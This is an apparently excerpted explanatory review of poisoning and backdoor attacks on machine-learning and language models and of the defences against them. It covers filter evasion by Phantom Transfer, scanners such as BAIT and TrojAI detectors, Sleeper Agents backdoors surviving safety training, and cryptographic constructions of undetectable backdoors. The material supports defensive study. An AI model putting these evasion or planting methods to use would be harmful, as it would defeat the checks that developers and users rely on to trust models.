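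A year after Tran and colleagues' paper, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) described poison that keeps its correct labels and does not show the trigger. The researchers ran the spectral filter on the class they knew was poisoned and let it flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images. A random choice of 135 images would have included at least 15 of them on average, so the poison was apparently more typical than the clean images along the direction the filter used. The filter is still in use, however, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process program code.

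### Other filters and their assumptions

Activation clustering also uses representations. It splits the examples with each label into two groups and treats a suspiciously small group as poison, because it assumes that poison forms a compact minority. But clustering can find groups in clean data too. *GradSentry* (2026) reports that one older clustering filter kept only 52% of the examples in a dataset without any poison, and another kept 57% in a different poison-free dataset.

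A word-frequency filter compares the suspect data with a reference dataset. Draganov and colleagues computed, for each word,

ratio = share of words in the suspect data ÷ (share of words in the reference data + a small constant)

and removed every example containing a word whose ratio exceeded a threshold. This assumes that the poison overuses particular words.

Perplexity filters remove text that a language model finds improbable. They would probably catch the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, but *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes poison that was more predictable than the clean examples. A perplexity filter that wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poison in one test and none in another. A related filter removes the examples on which a partly trained model has the highest loss. On two of three datasets, the poisoned examples all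 had lower losses than the clean ones. Removing the examples with the lowest losses would have caught them, but a defender who has not seen the poison does not know whether to remove the examples with the highest losses or the lowest.

An LLM judge can screen training data for suspicious meaning. In Draganov and colleagues' basic version, a language model first reads up to 1,000 examples and describes any suspicious themes. It then checks every example against that description. The method assumes that the poison's purpose is visible in the text of the examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an LLM judge and three anomaly detectors on poisoned questions and answers that were fluent and on topic. Most configurations detected no poison.

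Paraphrasing avoids the need to find the poison. Another model rewrites every answer in the training data, which should destroy any signal that depends on the exact wording but will not remove one that depends on the answer's content.

### Where screening works

Before testing their own attack, Draganov and colleagues checked their filters on three poisoned datasets from earlier research. One was a standard backdoor set that used a rare word as its trigger. The other two came from Betley and colleagues. For those two, Draganov's team told the judge how the attack worked and gave the word filter a clean version of the data for comparison.

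| Poisoned data | Caught by word frequency | Caught by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor set | 100% | 100% |
| Personal details that fit Hitler | 100% | 100% |
| Answers naming Israeli dishes | 0% | 100% |

The judge wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples in the standard set and almost none in the others. The second row shows how much it helps to tell the judge whose portrait to look for, since it can then recognise the harmless-looking pieces.

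A filter can also measure how much each example affects the model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) estimates how strongly each training example influenced a model that summarises text, then checks the meaning of the most influential fifth. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the filter caught more than 86% of the poison, and more than 88% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the clean examples. If the same rates held with 250 poisoned documents in a million, fewer than 2% of the flagged documents would be poisoned.

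### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues started from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers. They told a teacher model to love one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and had it write new answers that were as short as possible. They then discarded answers that matched any of about 100 patterns for the target, and any in which an LLM judge found favourable sentiment in three readings. The remaining data seemed meant only to teach a model to be brief. For instance, the pro-UK teacher explained an API as "A software intermediary."

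The four main student models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. After training, the researchers asked each student 50 versions of a question such as which country it liked best. Students trained on answers from a Gemma-3 teacher named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% for students trained on the same teacher's neutral answers.

The researchers then tried eleven defences, counting the random removal of 10% of the data as one. They tested word frequency and the LLM judge in two versions each. The basic versions had no knowledge of the attack. The informed word filter used the same teacher's neutral answers as its reference, and the informed judge received a full description of the attack, including the target. This is how much of the poisoned data each one caught:

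| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| LLM judge, basic | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| LLM judge, informed | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

On clean data, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge 7.8%. The word filter was therefore barely better than guessing, and the basic judge flagged clean data more often than poison. The informed judge did pick up some real hints. In the pro-UK data, it removed an answer that gave tea and rain as examples of liquids, and another that wrote the equation of a straight line as y = mx + c, as British schools do. But removing these examples made little difference to what the students learned:

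| Defence | GPT-4.1 naming Catholicism | Average over four students and four targets |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 64% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 74% | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 80% | 53% |
| LLM judge, basic | 74% | 53% |
| LLM judge, informed | 66% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 44% | 36% |

Each GPT-4.1 result comes from one trained model and 50 questions, so differences of ten points may be due to chance. The averages are more reliable. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the informed judge and paraphrasing marginal. That is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing reduced the average by about a third. Even after paraphrasing, the students named the target far more often than students trained on clean data.

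Paraphrasing may have done so little because very short answers leave little to rewrite. In one example, the paraphraser changed "Charlotte Bronte" to "By Charlotte Bronte". However, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits can pass through faithful paraphrases under stricter controls on meaning, even when the content opposes the trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that paraphrased data passed on traits in many configurations.

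The researchers tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 mini. Filtering with spectral signatures had no visible effect, as the student still named the four targets 72%, 78%, 65% and 36% of the time, compared with 66%, 78%, 59% and 36% after random removal. Activation clustering and two other outlier filters also failed.

The fifth defence was a classifier trained on labelled examples of clean data and of the poison for all four targets. No real defender would have such labelled examples. The classifier sorted examples into these five groups with 30% to 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, so the poison does leave some trace in individual examples. Removing every example it classified as poisoned eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the student still named the other targets between 34% and 56% of the time.

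### Auditing the trained students

Draganov and colleagues also tested whether questioning models trained on the pro-Reagan data could reveal the poisoning. Direct questions, such as what the model was loyal to, worked best. A GPT-5 judge given the answers flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models, compared with 30% for a clean one. It was much worse at identifying the problem, recognising an attempt to steer the model's opinions in 0% to 60% of evaluations, depending on the student model.

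The auditor got mixed results from starting a sentence and letting the model continue it. Petri, a tool that uses one model to probe another, hardly separated the poisoned models from the clean one. With its standard instructions, it scored the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for how much they needed attention, and the clean model 6.4.

The researchers then built a backdoored version, in which student models favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned a particular US president. Half of its 50,000 training examples were clean. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped the attack, and direct questions were much less effective than before. They raised suspicion in 0% to 80% of evaluations, depending on the student, compared with 10% for a clean model. The judge never identified the backdoor.

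### Limits of the Phantom Transfer result

All the training data was poisoned, except in the backdoor experiment and some smaller tests. The outlier filters therefore had no clean majority to compare the poison with, which makes their failure less informative than it looks. Draganov and colleagues also took the representations from a general-purpose text model that had not been trained on the poison, whereas Tran and colleagues' method relies on that training to amplify the signal. The results for the informed judge and paraphrasing are stronger evidence, because neither defence needs a clean majority.

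Phantom Transfer's success also depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was about as effective as one with twice as many of each. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. An attacker who controls only a tiny part of a large dataset might therefore achieve little with Phantom Transfer. Mixing in trusted clean data can weaken the attack, although Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen other kinds of poison.

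The strength of the effect was hard to predict. When GPT-4.1 was told to love Stalin, the data it wrote had almost no effect on any student model. In a test with 30 public figures, the largest student named Neil Armstrong 54 percentage points more often after training, but the median increase was only 5 points. With 5,000 poisoned answers, the attack succeeded more than half the time when the instructions were very open-ended, but less than a fifth of the time when they were moderately open-ended.

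Nobody knows how the preference gets through. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn similar associations in pretraining, so that if one model links a choice of words or examples to Britain, another will too. They tried to reproduce the effect by adding a steering vector to the teacher's representations. The resulting answers openly praised the target, yet in most cases students trained on them named it less than 20% of the time.

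All the answers were very short, so the findings may not extend to datasets of essays or long conversations. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless but did not test whether other people would notice a pattern. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* argues that the filtered data kept associations with the target, which might be used to detect the poison.

### What screening is still good for

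Screening remains useful against poison that has an odd trigger, false labels, gibberish or openly harmful content. An attacker has to avoid these features to get past it, which may make the attack weaker or less predictable. Screening also costs much less than training a large model and then discovering the problem. But a clean result means only that the data contains little of what the filter can recognise.

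Two studies show why developers should not rely on screening alone. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that defences which check examples one at a time have a fundamental limit. However, when Draganov and colleagues reconstructed two of the paper's attacks, a fully informed judge caught every example. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found in a stress test at Anthropic that training data could pass a monitor similar to those the company uses and still make a small research model misaligned.

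### Examining the dataset as a whole

Newer methods try to work out what a model would learn from a whole dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a search that builds a prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the candidates that best predict the answers in the data. If the best prompt describes a love of owls, a model trained on the data would probably learn that preference. Such methods will need testing on more than lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers eight new tasks in which hidden preferences pass from a teacher model to a student model, including summaries of news stories. In the summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while one for giraffes never did.

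Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, study preference data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's representation into features that people can often name, such as religious language or a refusal. They group similar examples and, for each group and each set of related features, compute

Δ = average of u inside the group − average of u outside it

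where u measures how much more the features appear in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. A large positive Δ suggests that the data will teach the model to express that concept more in that context. Subtracting the outside average matters because preferred answers tend to be longer, which makes many features more common in them throughout the dataset.

The predictions were tested by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset. Predictions based on features in the answers accounted for 90% of the variation in how much those features changed. Predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, partly because some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method also predicted that Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, and the trained model did score lower on safety.

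In a separate experiment, Bhalla and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data to teach a model traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, then substantially reduced most of these traits by changing how the model trained. They knew each trait in advance and used examples of it to build their detector, so the experiment does not test whether the method could find poison that nobody had described.

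## Can a backdoor be found in a finished model?

People who download a finished model rarely get its training data, so they usually can't screen it. They can still run the model on inputs of their choice and, if its weights are public, examine its internal values. Researchers have found many backdoors in these ways, but nearly all had been planted by researchers, and most had a fixed trigger and a fixed response.

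### Why ordinary tests miss it

A test reveals a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger or something close to it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. With exactly 32,000, the number of possible five-token triggers is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

Someone who tried a million of them every second would need about a billion years to get through the list.

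The search can be much easier in practice, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel's team planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor, almost regardless of their position in the prompt.

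Attackers can also make backdoors harder to find. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several triggers appear together, and others that respond to a topic or writing style, which no list of phrases would cover.

### Reconstructing a trigger for an image classifier

Image classifiers are easier to search because pixels are numbers, which a program can adjust by following gradients, and because the attacker's target can only be one of the model's classes. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for the smallest patch that forces the classifier to choose a given class, and repeats this for every class. If an attacker has planted a small patch that forces "speed limit", the search should find a much smaller patch for that class than for the others.

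The program describes a patch by its pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask gives each pixel a value from 0 (keep the image) to 1 (replace it with the pattern), so adding the patch to an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the program then searches for the m and Δ that minimise

average of L(x′, t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

Here L is the classifier's loss with t as the correct label, averaged over a set of clean images. The norm ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

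The next step is to look for an outlier. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, the method takes the median mask size across all classes, then the median distance from that median (the MAD), and computes

anomaly index = |mask size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. A class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. With a median mask of 100 pixels and a MAD of 10, a class whose mask covers only 12 pixels has an index of 5.9.

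If the mask sizes in clean models followed a normal curve, about a fifth of clean models with ten classes would have at least one mask small enough to raise an alarm at a threshold of 2. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that false alarms can also occur because the search finds a nearly perfect patch for a class that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such patch looked like an airplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable classification.

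Neural Cleanse also misses several kinds of trigger. It assumes that the trigger works on images of every class, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), so an attacker can evade it with a trigger that works only on one class, such as stop signs. It becomes less effective as triggers get larger, so a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, which needs a large mask, is harder to find. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Neural Cleanse missed both versions of an attack with an imperceptible trigger on CIFAR-10. Its search can also get stuck and miss the plain patches it was designed to find.

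### When the response is unknown too

A language model can write almost anything, so a defender usually knows neither the backdoor's trigger nor the response it produces. Text also makes gradient searches harder, because a token such as "cat" can't be changed by 1%. Some detectors for text classifiers handle this by treating the unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, then gradually adjusting the weights until a few likely trigger words stand out.

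*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called BAIT that searches for the response instead of the trigger. A model trained to give one fixed reply learns strong links between the reply's words, so once the first word appears, the rest tend to follow, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

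BAIT's developers measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. BAIT averaged 0.98 in their tests, compared with 0.61 for older methods. It cannot find a backdoor that doesn't trigger a fixed reply, such as one that makes a model write insecure code.

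### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that makes the model reveal its own trigger. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored ones often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger.
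2. Collect fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment before a few ordinary prompts and measure whether the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. Keep the ten best candidates and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The first step was productive. Depending on the model and task, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

The third step uses three signals. One comes from attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. When the trigger is present, the tokens of the ordinary prompt draw very little on it, as if the model processed the two separately. The second signal is that the model becomes more certain of its next token, because the backdoor narrows its choice of answers. The third is that its usual answer becomes less probable. The scanner combines them as

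score = average of (γ · A + δ · H + ζ · B)

where A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, and B is the scaled log-probability of its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the signals. A low score suggests a trigger.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36. The other six wrote insecure code in response to the trigger, and it caught five. On four families of models with the fixed sentence, it did better than two earlier tools:

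| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. A rate that high would make the scanner impractical for a website that hosts thousands of models. The published results for clean models cover only the check for a fixed response, not the check for insecure code.

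The scanner's first two steps need no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues claim this for the whole scanner, but they weighted the three signals differently for the two tasks and used a different final check for each. One check measured whether answers to unrelated questions became more alike, and the other counted security flaws in code. A defender who suspects another kind of harm would have to design a new check.

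The first step may also work less well on real attacks. Half of the examples in the team's fine-tuning data were poisoned, so the models probably memorised the trigger much more thoroughly than they would have from 250 documents among billions of tokens. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers, and its developers acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

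*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a backdoor triggered by a theme, an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the theme, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

### Findings of the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors (which it calls trojans) in finished models. Teams submitted detectors, and government evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. Most of the work came down to two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It was fast, but worked best on small models and when the team had similar models for comparison. Trigger reconstruction needed far more computing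 but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. These are the best results for it in some of the rounds:

| Task | Date | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Network security | February 2024 | 0.71 |
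| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The programme also sped up trigger reconstruction. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to examine one object detector, while a new tool took a few hundred seconds.

Reese and colleagues nevertheless call large language models a security crisis and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. The perfect scores came from a round in which the models had unusually simple backdoors. Their triggers and responses were fixed phrases, and each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tested the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, less reliable backdoors had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

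Many detectors were also fitted too closely to the models from one round. One team's entry for the fourth round did well on that round's image classifiers but poorly on those from the second and third. Another team's later entries generalised better across rounds than its earlier ones. Some detectors learned from large collections of models already labelled clean or backdoored, which a company checking a single downloaded model would not have.

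Detectors also had trouble with clean models. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Nobody planted this shortcut, but a detector can flag it as a backdoor and an attacker can exploit it like one.

### Probes and comparisons

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's representations. The TrojAI evaluators built theirs from averages:

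v = average of r when the backdoor is active − average of r when it is not

To test a new input, the probe computes v · r, where r is the model's representation of that input at one layer. A high value suggests that the backdoor is active.

On 40 language models, the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. Probes were nearly perfect (AUC 0.998) when models were trained to produce the attacker's phrase immediately after the trigger, but did worse (0.865) when the phrase could appear anywhere later in the text.

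These probes were trained on inputs that contained the trigger. A defender who had such inputs would already know about the backdoor. The results therefore show that the backdoor leaves a clear internal signal, but not that a defender could find the signal without them. Probes could still be useful for monitoring a deployed model if those trained on known backdoors also detected new ones.

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed success in finding the features behind a backdoor. The TrojAI evaluators could not isolate a backdoor feature in a question-answering model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with backdoors that switch a model from English to French or German. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing some other features suppressed the language switch. According to *Language Triggers Hijack Language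 Circuits*, backdoors of this kind partly reuse the components that normally determine a model's output language. A defender looking for a separate, suspicious component might therefore find only ordinary ones.

Another method is to compare a fine-tuned model with the original, or with a version fine-tuned on trusted data. In an exploratory 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on medical advice, of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. The researcher measured how far each model's representations had turned away from those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the shift was 28% as large as with 100%, and with 10% it was 45% as large.

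The models' answers revealed much less. LLM judges noticed little wrong with answers to open-ended questions until all the training data was bad. After an AI agent optimised the questions, the judges began to detect a problem when 50% of the data was bad.

The experiment suggests that comparing representations can give an earlier warning than questioning the model. However, it used generally bad advice and no trigger, so it did not test backdoor detection. The comparison model had also trained on good advice from the same source, which real defenders seldom have. Harmless differences in training data would shift representations too, and a defender who didn't know by how much could not tell which shifts were alarming.

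### From planted backdoors to unknown ones

There is some evidence that detectors work on models other than those they were built on. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 on a revised set of TrojAI language models at its first attempt, without adjustment. Microsoft's scanner caught both backdoored models that its developers had downloaded rather than made themselves, although these had the same kind of fixed response as most of the others.

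But these methods often do worse when the backdoors change. BAIT and ICLScan both performed worse on Microsoft's models than their developers had reported. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the model's belief that it is a certain year. They assumed the defender already knew the harmful behaviour, which should make the task easier. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

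Researchers also sometimes plant a different backdoor from the one they intended. When Bullwinkel's team first followed an earlier recipe for the insecure-code backdoor, the models learned two triggers, one for unsafe code and one for safe code. With neither trigger present, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 70%. An ordinary security test would probably have found the problem, so finding the backdoor in models like these would be little evidence that the scanner can find one that stays hidden. The team removed the second trigger before testing the scanner.

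Nobody has a representative sample of the backdoors that real attackers have planted, so we can't say what share of them a scanner would catch. If a scanner recovers a phrase that reliably makes a model misbehave, the defender can try the phrase and see the problem, whoever caused it. A scan that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect, and cryptographers have shown that some kinds could escape every efficient test.

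### Removing a backdoor

A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can add it to clean examples, keep their correct labels and train the model further on these examples to make it ignore the trigger. In one TrojAI team's tests on text models, removing backdoors with reconstructed triggers cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the method is less effective if the reconstruction differs from the real trigger.

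A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only train the model on other data and hope that the backdoor fades. In 2024 *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, showed that backdoors planted in language models can survive standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect. They probably survived because the new training did not include the trigger. That may also be why the language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues faded only slowly when the model was trained on clean data.

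Newer methods try to expose or remove the backdoor more directly. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which defenders can then use to remove the backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) aims to remove unknown backdoors by exploiting internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. A TrojAI method called Selective Amnesia makes a classifier forget both its normal task and the backdoor by retraining it on clean images with random labels, then restores the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled images.

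A method that destroys the model along with the backdoor is useless, so TrojAI measured both effects with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1. In a test on image classifiers, pruning weights alone scored 0.52. It left an attack success rate of 24% and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A network trained to correct a classifier's representations while it runs scored at least 0.94 and left an attack success rate of 7%, with little loss of accuracy. But this network was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and it only suppresses the backdoor, which stays in the weights.

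Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely is still an unsolved problem. Even when the known trigger no longer works, a defender cannot be certain that the model has no backdoor.

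## Are there backdoors that no efficient test can find?

Such backdoors exist if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant a backdoor that evades every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. The proof applies to any model if the defender can't see its weights, but only to a few simple kinds of network if the defender can.

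Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company may have built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a test examines a model and either flags it as backdoored or doesn't. Cryptographers measure the test by its advantage:

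advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A perfect test has an advantage of 1. A test that flags every model or decides by tossing a coin has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage.

"Efficient" and "negligible" have technical meanings here, which depend on a number n, roughly the length of the attacker's secret key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and 1 divided by any other fixed power of n. An attacker can therefore make detection practically impossible by choosing a longer key, which takes little extra computation.

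The proofs show that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also break a cryptographic scheme that experts believe to be secure. They are conditional because nobody has proved that secure cryptography is possible.

### A trigger that only the attacker can write

The construction for hidden weights uses digital signatures, which let people check who approved a message. The signer creates a secret signing key and a linked public verification key. The signing key is used to turn a message into a signature, a string of bits that depends on the message. Anyone with the verification key can check the signature but can't feasibly use the key to forge one. Secure signatures exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

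Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues begin with a simpler version that uses no cryptography. The attacker divides the input values into, say, 100 groups and secretly labels each group odd or even. The backdoor activates if the number of non-negative values in every group matches its label. An ordinary input has about one chance in 10³⁰ of matching all the labels, so normal testing will not reveal the backdoor. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one value per group. But anyone who examines the network can read the labels and use the backdoor too.

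Signatures solve this problem, because the model needs only the verification key:

1. The attacker creates a signing key and a verification key, and keeps the signing key secret.
2. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, with the verification key built in.
3. The checker treats each input as three parts: a message w, a requested answer y and a possible signature s.
4. If s is a valid signature of w and y together, the model outputs y. Otherwise, it outputs what the original model would have.

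To use the backdoor, the attacker signs w and y with the secret key and writes the signature into the part of the input reserved for s. If a signature has n bits, the attacker changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, including the one for y. In the bank's case, these bits could encode details that nobody would question.

If signatures are secure, no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from the original by submitting inputs and comparing answers. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so the program would have to forge one without the signing key.

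The same argument covers defenders who have the weights and try to reconstruct the trigger. They may find the signature checker and conclude that somebody has tampered with the model, but they can't produce an input that activates the backdoor. Even someone who has collected many triggered inputs can't make a new one, because old signatures don't help in signing new messages.

Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. However, a developer would probably notice that training had no effect.

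### Hiding a backdoor in visible weights

To hide the backdoor from someone who can read the weights, the attacker has to make them look like the weights of an honest model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer's weights are random and training never changes them. The network's answer is the sign of

w₁ · cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + … + wₘ · cos(2π(gₘ · x + bₘ))

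where x is the input, the g's and b's are random, and training sets only the w's.

An honest developer draws the g's from a normal distribution. The attacker instead chooses a secret list of numbers k and draws the g's so that each product g · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos(θ), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

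Detecting this bias in the g's is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't feasibly find these vectors, and new encryption standards depend on that being true. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. It relies on a different assumption, that nobody can efficiently find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables.

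The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client could therefore receive a backdoored model even with proof that the company had run the right program on the right data.

The result also limits what tests can establish about adversarial examples. Even if a training method of this kind produced only models with no adversarial examples, an attacker could make a model that no efficient test could distinguish from them, but in which every input had an adversarial example.

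This backdoor is weaker than the signature version in that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain k, then use it on any input. More seriously, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that people without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples than those the key provides, so the key gives the attacker no special power.

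### A secret that honest networks also contain

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for deeper networks that gives its owner an advantage. It makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, the reverse of the usual adversarial example. An attacker might use it to make a system miss a difference it should detect.

The network's first layer multiplies the input by random weights that training never changes, reducing n values to m. The attacker picks a secret list z of n values, each +1 or −1, and draws the weights so that the layer turns z into almost zero. Adding z to any input then barely affects the output.

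Planting z hardly changes the overall distribution of the weights, because honest layers contain such lists by chance. For a random list, the probability that all m results are within a small fraction κ of their usual size is roughly κᵐ. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, so the expected number that meet this condition is about

2ⁿ × κᵐ

This is at least 1 if κ is 2^(−n/m) or more. If an honest layer reduces 10,000 inputs to 100, there is probably a list that it shrinks by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰. Finding such a list is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard. The attacker knows one only because they chose it before drawing the weights.

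The guarantee holds even against tests with unlimited computing power, but it allows them an advantage roughly proportional to √(m/n), where the layer reduces n values to m. The researchers demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, using a layer that reduced 784 values to 256. There √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fairly good test for a network of that size. The researchers left the exact figure for future work.

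The construction also requires later layers not to shrink their inputs much in any direction, which rules out the usual final layer that reduces its input to ten class scores. The demonstration therefore used a network that outputs representations instead of labels.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any trained network, provided that developers obfuscate their models before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate a model to protect its trade secrets or training data. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated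 versions apart.

The attacker converts the network into a circuit of logical operations, adds a backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short secret seed into a longer string that looks random. The proof compares three circuits:

1. The honest circuit has no backdoor.
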